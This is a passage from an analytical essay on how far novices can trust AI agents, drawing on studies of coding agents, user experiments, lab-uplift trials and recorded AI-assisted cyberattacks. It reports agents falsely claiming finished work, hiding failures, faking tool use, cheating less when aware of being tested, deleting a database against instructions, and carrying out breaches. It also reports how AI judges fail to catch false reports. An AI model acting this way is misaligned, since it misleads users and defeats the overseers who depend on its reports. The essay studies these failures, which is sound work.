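Guo and colleagues set up the obstacles on purpose, so their rates don't show how often agents mislead people in ordinary use. For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 20,574 real coding sessions and used an AI model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had reported inaccurately on its own work. Among problems of any kind that the sessions showed were resolved, the agent corrected only 3% unprompted and 91% after the developer objected.

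The data include only the false reports that developers noticed and objected to, and omit any that fooled them. Developers who share their sessions publicly are also probably more skilled than the average novice.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled reports whether or not anyone had complained about them. They compared 435 reports with records of the work and found that 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. Of those 162, 57 contained three or more such claims. The 37.24% is not a failure rate, because a report with one such claim may still describe mostly sound work.

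Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated its success, often after doing real work. One agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see all the serious security findings, but the search page still requested only 100. A novice would probably have thought the list was complete, though an expert might have wondered why it stopped at exactly 100.

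Another agent tested a plugin in isolation, using a stand-in for the program the plugin had to work with, and assured the user that it would start normally. When the user tried it, it hung. The user needed no expertise to notice the failure, but had to spend more time on it. Across all the challenged cases, users sent an average of 4.3 further messages to sort out the problem.

### Why agents misreport their work

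An explanation of false success reports has to cover both why agents leave work undone and why they don't report it. Aditya Singhal, a scientist at Amazon who works on AI agents, told Nolan that the people who grade answers in training tend to prefer long ones. Because long answers are expensive to produce, developers then train models to be concise, and if they go too far, the model does less than its operator asked. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also pointed to training meant to save computing power.

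This could explain the unread files but not the claim to have read them. The leading hypothesis for the false claim is that training rewards apparent success. Smyth and colleagues take the idea from *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a 2026 essay by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which describes agents that oversell incomplete work. During training, a model attempts a task and a grader scores the attempt. If the grader cannot tell whether the work is complete, a convincing claim of success scores as well as finished work, and admitting a gap may score lower. Training then makes such claims more likely. This does little harm on easy tasks, because the agent does the work anyway, but on long or tedious tasks the work takes much more effort than the claim.

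Smyth and colleagues also suggest that the grader may never have rewarded a false claim. If every training task was easy enough to finish, agents always did the work they reported, and nothing in training taught them to distinguish doing the work from reporting it done. An agent that had learned to claim completion would have behaved like one that had learned to complete the work, until it met a task it was inclined to leave unfinished.

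Some evidence supports the idea that graders rewarded false claims. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false statements about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. They also cite METR's finding that cheating is concentrated on its hardest tasks, as one would expect if agents claim success when the work gets difficult. Advani found the reverse pattern in the coding agents. When they failed and stated an outcome, they claimed success 88.2% of the time on the easiest tasks and 70.1% on the hardest. These findings may not really conflict, because Advani's agents were much older and a false claim of success can be an honest mistake. Nobody has yet tested the hypothesis by changing only the grader and measuring the effect on overclaiming.

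Guo and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, which doesn't assume that agents were rewarded for false claims. A failed tool often returns only a short line of text, and agents may treat it as a minor glitch and carry on as if the tool had worked. This explanation fits the cases where agents concealed obstacles better than it fits OverclaimBench, where the tools worked.

If training does reward apparent success, it teaches agents to persuade whoever judges the result, and novices are the most likely to be misled because they cannot check the work. Smyth and colleagues cite earlier research in which training on human ratings made models better at convincing evaluators without an equal gain in correctness.

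### Whether another AI can catch a false report

A novice who doubts an agent's report can ask a second AI model to judge it. Advani tested how well this works using AUROC, which is the chance that the judge finds a randomly chosen conversation that ended in a false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen one that ended in a real success. Ties count as half. A judge that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

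Advani tried five models as judges of the customer-service conversations, each with five sets of instructions. Three of the models also judged with the full specification of what the agent should have achieved. The best configuration, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed, scored 0.64. On the coding agents' records, the best judge scored 0.54. The judges tended to accept confident language as evidence that the task was complete, so they rated agents that admitted failure as more suspicious than agents that falsely claimed success.

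A simple statistical program that learned from labelled examples did much better, scoring 0.83 on the customer-service conversations and 0.95 on the coding agents' records. Advani reports that when each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of conversations, the program caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. That comparison is unfair to the judge because the published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the program's test set but about 45% of the judge's. Even a perfect judge could have caught only about 22% by flagging a tenth of the conversations. The AUROC scores don't have this problem, and they still favour the program. But the program needs labelled examples from the same kind of work, so a novice could use one only if somebody else had built it. Its score fell to about 0.67 when it was moved between airline and retail tasks.

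The judges in Advani's tests were also older models. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a report and the record of the work, and asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The model caught 59.71% of them. When a structured procedure required it to extract each claim and compare it with the record, it caught 86.98% and raised fewer false alarms.

These catch rates apply to single claims. When the 50-step agent that presents 80% of its failures as successes reports success, the report is true 41% of the time. If the catch rates also held for whole reports, 63% of the success reports that the plain request did not flag would be true, as would 84% of those that the structured procedure did not flag. A novice could make the plain request without help.

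The second model needs an accurate record to work from. Smyth and colleagues describe METR's findings on an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. Some agents expected the scorer to inspect their records, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 records contained clear signs of faked tool use. Evidence that the agent cannot control is safer. In the robot tasks, a fresh AI judge used camera images to catch most of the false claims.

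### Whether newer models report more honestly

AI companies now look for false reports by their own models and discuss them in system cards, the safety documents they release with new models. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores false claims of completion in its cards for the Claude 5 models, and acknowledges in the Claude Opus 5 card that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success as a misaligned behaviour in coding work.

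Agents still give misleading reports of their work. In OverclaimBench, Claude Fable 5 gave a misleading report in 40 of the 53 reviews it left incomplete. After the problems with o3, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure, with mixed results. When Guo and colleagues asked GPT-5 for a document that did not exist, it never passed off an invented document as the one requested. But when the document was real and GPT-5 had no tool for downloading it, it concealed the failure in 72.5% of runs. The later GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports in 93.6% of the OverclaimBench reviews they left incomplete.

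Newer models are not always more honest. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models". It more often complied with a developer's standing instructions to assert things it knew to be false. This behavior is related to falsely reporting completed work, but it isn't the same.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an early outside test of Claude Fable 5.2, which was released in November 2026. On a benchmark that tempts models to take shortcuts, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. It still seemed to overclaim about as much as Opus 5.5, though this result was tentative and based on a few days' work. In some runs, Fable 5.2 misdescribed its own solution, giving numbers that differed from those in its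 code. Its account was convincing enough that peralice at first suspected the automatic grader was raising false alarms. A novice would have had even less reason to trust the grader over the model's account.

Laboratory figures may also make the newest models look more trustworthy than they are. When peralice added a line to one task saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that awareness of being tested influenced a substantive choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, and in 35% of those for Mythos 5.1. The system card gives little indication of how much this awareness changed the results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra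 System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

In the real sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, which run to April 2026, developers objected less and less often per message, but inaccurate reports made up a growing share of the problems they raised. This suggests that agents improved at the work faster than at describing it, though it doesn't show that false reports became more frequent, because objections overall became rarer. If so, p in the formula is rising faster than f is falling. A success report still becomes more reliable as p rises, but when the agent fails, the novice is nearly as likely as before to be told that it succeeded.

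## What novices notice and what they miss

A false report does harm only if the operator believes it. In several experiments, researchers recorded which of an AI's mistakes people caught while working with it. Novices caught few mistakes in most of these experiments, but experts often did little better.

### Twenty professionals and a hidden flaw

The senior designer who accepted a meaningless attrition model was one of 20 professionals in an experiment by Ma and colleagues, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft. All 20 worked at the same large technology company as designers, product managers, software engineers or data scientists. They each had the same agent and 30 minutes for a task the company had given to job applicants, who had several days and no AI. Ma and colleagues chose the task to draw out the circular error the designer made, predicting a label from the data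 used to invent it.

Eight participants counted as experts and twelve as novices, by their own ratings of their data science skills. Graders scored each notebook for completeness (whether it had the required parts) and validity (whether the analysis was sound). Participants also answered questions about what they had just made. The novices' notebooks were on average 14.6% more complete than the experts', but slightly less valid.

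| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the whole analysis and produced example outputs | 6 of 12 | 2 of 8 |
| Average validity | 50% | 59% |
| Average understanding of their own work | 22% | 51% |
| Could explain which data their model used | 1 of 10 | 4 of 7 |
| Trained models that contained the circular flaw | 7 of 9 | 4 of 6 |
| Participants who noticed the circular reasoning | 0 | 2 |

The experts understood their work much better, but their notebooks were hardly more trustworthy. If one more expert's model had contained the flaw, 83% of the experts' models would have had it, compared with 78% of the novices'. Two novices produced models without the flaw, apparently without knowing there was anything to avoid.

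Being an expert didn't guarantee understanding. Three of the eight experts scored zero, including one who handed the work to three subagents and ran out of time before looking at the result. Three experts and five novices could not say afterwards whether the data recorded who had left the company, although the brief stated plainly that it did not.

Only two of the eight experts (25%) noticed the most important error, though some never got far enough to have a model to inspect. The catch rate in the worked example was 80%. Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test, because they studied only 20 people from one company, doing one task with one agent.

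The time limit probably exaggerated the trade-off between checking work and finishing it. The participants who understood their work best produced notebooks that were 30% complete on average, compared with 76% for the rest. With a week, someone could perhaps have both understood the work and finished the notebook. But more time would not necessarily have made a novice competent at checking. One designer spent the whole session asking the agent sensible questions, finished with almost nothing built, and could not recall the specifics afterwards.

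Novices also had little sense of how well things were going. The more participants trusted AI beforehand, the more confident they were in the result (a correlation of 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match), but trust was not clearly related to how complete or valid the result was. Seven of the twelve novices were less involved in the work than they had said they usually would be, and none was more involved. Among the experts, three were less involved than they had said and five were more involved.

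### Errors on the page and errors behind it

Some of the novices who missed the flaw were trying to find mistakes. One said, "I don't understand it and cannot really pick out issues", but kept reading. Another read most of the agent's replies aloud. Both scored 38% on validity. A third had agents criticise each other's work and ended up with a complete notebook that still contained the flaw.

Ma and colleagues then took the agent away and gave everyone a flawed plan and a flawed notebook to review. Most participants caught mistakes that were plain from the text. For example, 70% objected that an analysis of a software tool had left out people who did not use it. Hardly anybody caught mistakes that required comparing a statement with the numbers behind it. None of the 20 participants pointed out that the notebook reported a correlation of about −0.005, which is practically no relationship,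 but its commentary explained what a negative relationship would mean.

Experts share this weakness, so it narrows their advantage over novices. AI can also take over at least some of the work of comparing claims with evidence, as GPT-6 Astra did when it checked coding agents' reports against the record.

### When a novice makes the result worse

The formula for the worked example left out the harm operators do when they reject correct answers. Suppose an AI is right with probability p, and the operator rejects a share r of its correct answers and corrects a share d of its wrong ones. Together they are right with probability p(1 − r) + (1 − p)d. The operator improves on the AI only if (1 − p)d is greater than pr, which means they correct more answers than they spoil. If the AI is right 80% of the time, d has to be more than four times r.

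In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of mistake. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 novices, members of the public recruited online, to judge whether a tutor's praise for a pupil was effective. Everyone first completed a short training module. Participants received advice from GPT-4, which the researchers arranged to be right 80% of the time. Overall, the novices scored 74.7% and the tutors 71.2%. These scores include a round without advice, which the table shows separately.

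| | Novices | Tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without advice | 71.4% | 69.6% |
| Accuracy with advice | 75.5% | 71.6% |
| Correct advice rejected (r) | 11% | 18% |
| Wrong advice corrected (d) | 20% | 30% |

In 100 judgments with advice, the novices changed about nine correct answers to wrong ones and corrected four wrong ones. The tutors corrected six but changed more than 14 correct answers to wrong ones. Both groups would have scored higher, at 80%, by accepting all the advice. The novices came closer to that score because they deferred to the advice more often.

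Deferring to the AI hurt novices' accuracy when it was wrong. They got 46% of those questions right without advice, but only 20% with the wrong advice. Written reasons from the AI made people more willing to accept its advice, good or bad. If people had kept accepting and rejecting advice at the same rates, the tutors would have overtaken the novices once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time.

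The tutors may not have been experts at this task. Without advice they did no better than the public, so they had little extra knowledge with which to correct the AI. Each judgment also took only seconds and didn't depend on the others. A novice who follows an AI will be right as often as the AI is. An 80% success rate is good enough for a single judgment, but at that rate per step, an AI would almost never complete 50 dependent steps without an error.

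Novices with AI also did worse than AI alone in a study of problems closer to misuse. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer. Accuracy was about 5% for novices with only the internet and just over 17% for those with access to several AI models. The paper reports the second group as 4.16 times as accurate, which seems to be a ratio of odds. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, though the experts worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

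Yet the models often did better alone than when novices used them. On the benchmark where the experts stayed ahead of the novices, the best model alone scored 49%, the experts 33% and the novices with AI 25%. The comparison is a little unfair to the novices, who had to choose between models without knowing which was best. The novices beat every model on a general test of hard academic questions, but a few of them had found some of that test's questions online.

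Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Most of the novices tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when models gave different answers. Novices have little basis for choosing between conflicting answers. Their confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. Novices who said they were 100% sure were right about 45% of the time with AI and about 35% of the time without it.

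Novices may therefore be part of what limits their own results. If so, agents could improve those results by leaving novices less to do. A person who hands over the whole task has far fewer chances to ignore good advice or pick the wrong answer than one who consults a chatbot. The models in this study, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, date from 2025. Better models make a novice's corrections less valuable, because a novice who rejects answers at the same rate will reject more correct ones.

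Some errors that novices cannot see protect the public, because they mislead people who ask dangerous questions. Zhang and colleagues observed that a plausible wrong answer to such a question often deterred people more than a refusal did. People can easily recognise a refusal, and a determined person may then look elsewhere. A wrong answer can waste that person's effort while making them more confident.

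### Whether physical work changed the result

AI models that answer questions well may not help novices succeed in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this, run by the research organisation Active Site. It involved 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models without the usual safety filters. Participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks relevant to biological misuse, and could attempt each one as often as they liked.

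The large advantage seen in the computer-based study did not appear. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on intermediate steps, with more people reaching 21 of the 22 that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

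So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success. The trial is reasonable evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

Unnoticed errors may explain part of the result. On one task the models frequently gave wrong information. Participants with AI requested their first materials sooner than the others, but were about as likely to request the right ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or to ask a useful follow-up question. The trial cannot separate this from the difficulty of the manual work, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between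 the second week and the eighth, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping as they gained experience, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The low completion rates surprised forecasters. Experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) had expected 12% of participants to finish without AI and 27% with it. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift.

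METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped run the trial, notes that such experiments measure a model's ability and its user's skill together. Many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Someone with months to practise might do better. But the trial supplied a working laboratory and materials, which a novice acting alone would have to obtain.

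Other evidence is mixed. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* covers a report by Britain's AI Security Institute, whose internal studies found that novices with access to AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. The institute also found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for one kind of dangerous work. Two small laboratory studies listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) were inconclusive. One, with eight participants, found no evidence that AI helped, and the other, with ten, suggested that it might.

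Newer models have had less testing of this kind. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's new model, Beam, with Kimi K3 in a trial where 20 people planned harmful biological work on paper. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial was too small to show this so firmly, especially since one unusual participant strongly affected the averages. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

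In all these laboratory studies, people did the physical work and AI advised them, so the results are weak evidence about novices whose agents can do the whole task on a computer. They suggest that when a task still requires manual work, a novice gains only part of the agent's skill.

### How users discover that an agent has failed

First-time users can miss even failures that happen in front of them. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people use an agent for the first time, on tasks such as planning a holiday or making slides. The agents were Manus and OpenAI's Operator, both from 2025. Fourteen participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website that blocked the agent. Operator generally froze without an error message, and many users did not notice anything was wrong. Others blamed their computer's security settings or themselves.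 One participant said, "I didn't realize it was failing," and attributed this to not knowing the platform.

People can tell that an agent has stalled only if they know roughly how long the work should take. Novices would probably learn this quickly, and they already caught some errors in the content. One noticed that Manus had recommended courses that did not exist. Participants were charitable even when tasks failed, but they still saw a difference between the agents. For making slides, where Operator often got stuck, they rated its usability at 70 out of 100 and Manus's at 91.

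Experienced users have a different problem. They expect the failures they consider most serious to be the hardest to notice. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) identified 23 kinds of failure from 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents. They then showed 73 experienced users examples of these failures and asked how serious and how noticeable each would be. The users rated both getting around a security control and reporting work that was never done as serious and hard to notice. In one post, a user described finding out later that an agent had reported updating all 15 files but left one unchanged.

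People also forget many of the failures they do notice. When Mittal and colleagues asked participants to describe a failure from memory, only 36 of the 73 gave a specific example, and their examples covered 14 of the 23 kinds of failure. After participants had read examples, each of the 23 kinds was familiar from experience to at least one of them. Excessive flattery or apology was familiar to 13 of the 16 people asked about it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

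Participants who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than participants who had not. Experience may have taught them what to look for, but the ratings would look much the same without any learning, because people can only report failures they noticed. Only 5 of 17 participants said an agent had ever bypassed a security control, and some of the other 12 may have had it happen without knowing.

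Some users changed their habits after a failure. One now always reviews the full list of code changes instead of trusting the agent's summary. That works for someone who can read code, but a novice would have to rely on the summary.

What people can notice also depends on how a company has set up the agent. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 695 documented incidents in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, and argue that the same model can fail differently on the same task depending on how much it does before a person is involved again. In 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a founder's live database despite an instruction to change nothing, and the founder found out only after the data was gone. If the agent had been required to explain clearly what it was about to do and wait for approval, even a novice would have had a chance to refuse.

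Such a collection, like the Reddit posts, includes only failures that somebody noticed, so reports probably undercount novices' failures most. Potts and Sudhof's *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) gives an idea of how large the undercount might be. They had AI models label about 27,000 ChatGPT conversations for the user's skill with AI and for failures. A failure counted as visible if the user showed some sign of noticing it, such as correcting the chatbot.

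Among the most skilled users, 64% of conversations contained a failure, and 59% of those failures were visible. Among the least skilled, 24% contained a failure, and only 12% of those were visible. Someone counting only visible failures would find about 38 per 100 conversations among the most skilled users and three per 100 among the least skilled, a 13-fold difference. The actual difference was less than threefold, and it arose partly because the skilled users had harder tasks.

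The true gap may be smaller. The labels counted pushing back against the AI as a sign of skill, and pushing back also makes failures visible, so the two measures were bound to correlate to some extent. The conversations were also with chatbots from 2023 to mid-2025, not agents, and the labels measured skill with AI rather than knowledge of the task. A user who was fluent with AI but knew no data science could have argued with the agent at length about the attrition model and still missed the invented label.

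## What recorded attacks by low-skilled operators show

Some people with little skill have already used AI to commit crimes, and a few left detailed records. In 2026, security researchers recovered notes, software and AI conversations from several attackers. Unlike participants in an experiment, these attackers chose their own goals and faced real defenders.

Low-skilled attackers predate agents. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) contrasts skilled hackers with those derided as "script kiddies", who didn't understand computers or security and used tools that other people had written. A novice therefore gains from an agent only what it adds to those tools. An agent can try something else when a fixed tool would fail because the target differs from what the tool's author expected.

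### Six hundred devices in 55 countries

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking operator got into more than 600 firewalls, devices that filter traffic entering a network, in over 55 countries. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a report from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, attributes the campaign to one person or a small group, probably motivated by money, who relied on at least two commercial AI services. The owners had left these firewalls without basic protections.

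AWS rated the operator's own skill as low to medium. The operator could run standard tools and automate routine jobs, but could not work out why an attempt had failed or improvise an alternative. AI partly made up for this by producing so much software for the campaign that an investigator would normally have suspected a well-resourced team of developers. The operator got from the firewalls into several organisations' internal networks, copied complete sets of login details and targeted backup systems. Attacks on backups can be preparation for a ransom demand, but AWS mentions none.

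The operator made much less progress against better defences. The campaign's notes record repeated failures, and the final assessment of one victim described its key systems as "well-protected". The operator tended to leave such targets and look for easier ones.

Either the operator or the AI, which wrote some of the campaign's reports, noticed these failures and wrote them down. But the operator could not find the cause and get it repaired. The AI's plans included accurate instructions, expected success rates and time estimates, yet the operator struggled whenever a network did not match the plan.

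According to AWS, the software worked for the operator's narrow purpose but failed in unusual cases. Such faults would lose a business customers, but they mattered less to this operator, who could miss some targets and still succeed. The report gives no total for the devices the operator tried. At the 2% success rate used earlier for an attacker with 1,000 targets, 600 successes would take about 30,000 attempts, which software can make cheaply.

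### Fourteen companies and a CV

In June 2026 the security researchers at OALABS published *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, which describes a case in which agents did far more of the work. It analyses more than 1,000 agent sessions left by an operator who breached at least 14 companies, mainly with Claude Code. The operator was running the agents on somebody else's server. The server's owner found out, copied the operator's whole working folder and gave it to the researchers.

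*Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) quotes an analysis of the recorded attacks, which concluded that the operator often gave only vague instructions. Claude then found a way in, confirmed it had access and collected the data. The agents' safeguards produced only ten objections across all the sessions. The models were already at least a generation old when the analysis appeared, and Uren argues that a model anyone can run at home could now do the same.

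Claude did most of the checking described in published accounts of the logs. It tested whether it had access and wrote a report on each successful breach. flyingpenguin's *Mythos Buster*, a blog post about the case, quotes a message in which the operator asked Claude, before it wrote a report, whether an attacker had a chance of taking control of a system. An expert could have judged that from the evidence, but this operator relied on Claude's opinion.

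The skilled group behind the 2025 espionage campaign had to validate what Claude told it. Neither Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* nor TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* describes the low-skilled operator validating results or acting on a false one. Some results may still have been false. An operator who cannot recognise a false result won't complain about it, so the logs may contain little sign of it.

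The logs do not show that the operator made any money. TechRadar reports that OALABS found no evidence of the operator selling the data or extorting the victims, and Help Net Security adds that nothing in the logs confirms a theft of funds. Claude had estimated the value of the stolen information and ranked the companies in a report titled "Goldmine". A novice cannot easily check such estimates, and even valuable data earns nothing until somebody pays for it. The operator may have arranged payment somewhere the logs did not cover, but the lack of evidence could be explained just as well by Herley's argument that turning access into money is often the hard part.

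The operator also failed to see the risk of being identified. At one point the operator asked Claude to edit a CV that gave a full name, location and education history, and at another confirmed a home internet address to the agent. Both exchanges left evidence on a stranger's server. But the agent did what the operator asked, and neither exchange interfered with the attacks, so nothing alerted the operator to the risk.

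### What separates the two cases

| | Operator who reached 600 devices | Operator who breached 14 companies |
|---|---|---|
| AI's main role | Wrote plans, instructions and software | Carried out most of the work |
| Who had to adapt when something failed | Largely the operator | Largely the agent |
| Where progress stopped | At well-defended systems | No confirmed income |
| What the operator overlooked | Files left on an open server | Logs and personal details left on a stranger's server |

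In the firewall campaign, the difficulty of the target seems to have limited what the operator could do. In the other case, agents filled most of the gaps in the operator's skill. This is probably partly because the firewall operator used AI mainly to plan and write code, and so had to cope personally when a network differed from the plan. Claude Code could read an unexpected response and change its approach without consulting anyone. If this explanation is right, having AI carry out the attack instead of advising on it removed much of what held back the firewall operator.

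But the 14 companies the agent got into in the second case may also have been poorly defended. Published accounts do not say how many companies it failed to get into. The operator was also not a complete beginner, since the working folder held several agent installations stolen from other people, although Claude took part in at least one of those thefts.

### What attackers' existing skills add

In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the networking company Cisco's security research group, studied a wider range of attackers, using files and conversation logs that the attackers had accidentally exposed. These attackers had all levels of skill, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Cisco Talos concluded that an operator's existing skill largely determines what they can achieve with AI. Unskilled operators got malware that more or less worked but could do little to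 improve it, while some skilled operators built systems that ran whole operations unattended.

One operator who understood little about programming had an AI model write software for knocking websites offline, and seemed to already control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. After receiving the software, the operator complained that devices were not connecting properly. The model made several rounds of changes before it began to object, and the operator then had to keep persuading it to continue. A programmer could have fixed the software without the model's help. A model that refuses halfway through a project may therefore hinder novices more than experts, though Cisco Talos found that safeguards seldom achieved much overall.

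Another operator knew the bulk email business well but had limited programming skills, and left AI to build and run a system for finding out which of tens of millions of old or third-party addresses still worked. When the AI produced implausible statistics, such as a report that all 2,050 messages sent had arrived, the operator regularly noticed and told it to find the fault. But the messages failed an authentication check throughout the recorded period, and one large email provider began restricting them. The AI spent much of its time fixing problems that its own earlier changes had caused. The operator knew enough about email to recognise bad results, but not enough to get the system working properly.

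Repeated attempts had mixed results. A junior security tester, whose activity may have been partly legitimate, had an agent try to log in to a website around 1.9 million times, and every attempt failed. Another operator had a list of 9,180 machines to attack, and the recovered files contain data from 54 targets. If the operator tried every machine, the success rate was about 0.6%, which may be enough for someone who doesn't care whose data they get.

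Cisco Talos confirmed payments to an operator who used other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, with as many as 582 connected at once. But it rated the operator as intermediate, not a novice, and found no direct link between the AI conversations and the mining software.

Some unskilled people have AI search for security flaws, then submit its reports unchecked to companies that pay rewards for them. Cisco Talos expects most of these reports to be of little value and their senders to be unable to answer questions about them. The companies then have to work out which reports are true.

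These cases support the view that expertise still matters, with two reservations. Analysts judged the operators' skill partly from the same files that showed the results, so some operators may have looked more skilled because their projects went well. The report's cases were also chosen to show a range of uses, so they cannot show how often novices fail.

Anthropic reached a different conclusion from a larger sample, 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It found attackers using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. It argued that high-risk attackers in its data now differed from low-risk ones in how they coordinated AI systems, and no longer in technical skill. Virtual Uncle's *The Gap Between Elite Hackers and Amateurs Just Collapsed*, a blog summary, reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 distinct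 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

The two conclusions are compatible because a count of the techniques an attacker tried includes those that failed. A novice who gives an agent one broad instruction may end up trying almost as many techniques as an expert and still succeed less often.

It is also becoming harder to tell from an attack who is behind it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes a political activist, several people seeking money and a state spy who each sustained campaigns against multiple victims that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. Anthropic no longer treats sophistication as a reliable sign of who is responsible. Investigators who see only the attack may therefore mistake a novice for an expert.

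### Attacks with no person involved

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published in November 2026, describes an operation by Russian-speaking attackers. Google's analysts believe it was the first attack that AI ran from beginning to end with no human involved, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026). The system found weaknesses, prepared attacks and launched them. Stolen data on its server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education.

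Nobody needed to check the work along the way, so an operator who caught few errors would not have held this system back. It is unknown whether the operators were novices. Building the system probably took expertise, but running it may take much less. One of its files contained instructions on where to enter the keys for the AI services, so the builder may have intended it for other people. Otto quotes Google as expecting attackers to keep using such systems, partly because of the "low barrier to entry".

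Other attackers use systems that anyone can download. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) cites an FBI warning about one that attackers had used since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare and other sectors. Like the script kiddies' tools, these systems let many people without expertise use one expert's work, but they can also change tactics in response to what they find. For now they work quickly rather than stealthily, and a novice might not realise how much evidence they leave, which makes them easier to catch.

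Many AI-written attacks do not work. After software makers fixed two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits for them appeared within days, and Otto reports that most did not work and were probably written by AI. Google complained of a flood of such attacks whose makers claimed they worked. Criminals can often see that an attack has failed and try another, so the false claims may only delay them. They also waste the time of defenders, who have to work out which threats are real.

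### How common such attacks have become

Miessler (2026), in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, introduced a database of cyberattacks since 2023 in which the attackers used AI or are credibly suspected of having done so. By 17 November 2026, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) listed 289 of them:

| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks in which AI did some of the attacking itself |
|---|---|---|
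| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 (16%) |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 (45%) |

AI ran 25 of the 289 attacks on its own and 67 semi-autonomously. In the other 197 it assisted a person, for example by imitating an executive's voice on the phone. The database lists AI use as confirmed in 146 attacks, supported by strong evidence in 110 and suspected in 33.

The count of 25 autonomous attacks doesn't measure how many operators were novices, because an expert can build a system that runs alone and a novice can closely supervise an agent without understanding what it does.

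Markovic quotes Google's assessment that intrusions by AI agents work like earlier ones and exploit known weaknesses, but that their speed and scale pose a new challenge for defenders. If agents were enabling people with little skill, we would expect familiar attacks on badly protected targets. But skilled attackers also use familiar methods when these are enough, so this does not establish who was responsible.

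Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, describes hackers turning into "AI agent babysitters". That role could suit a novice if it means restarting a stalled agent, but less so if it means correcting the agent's work.

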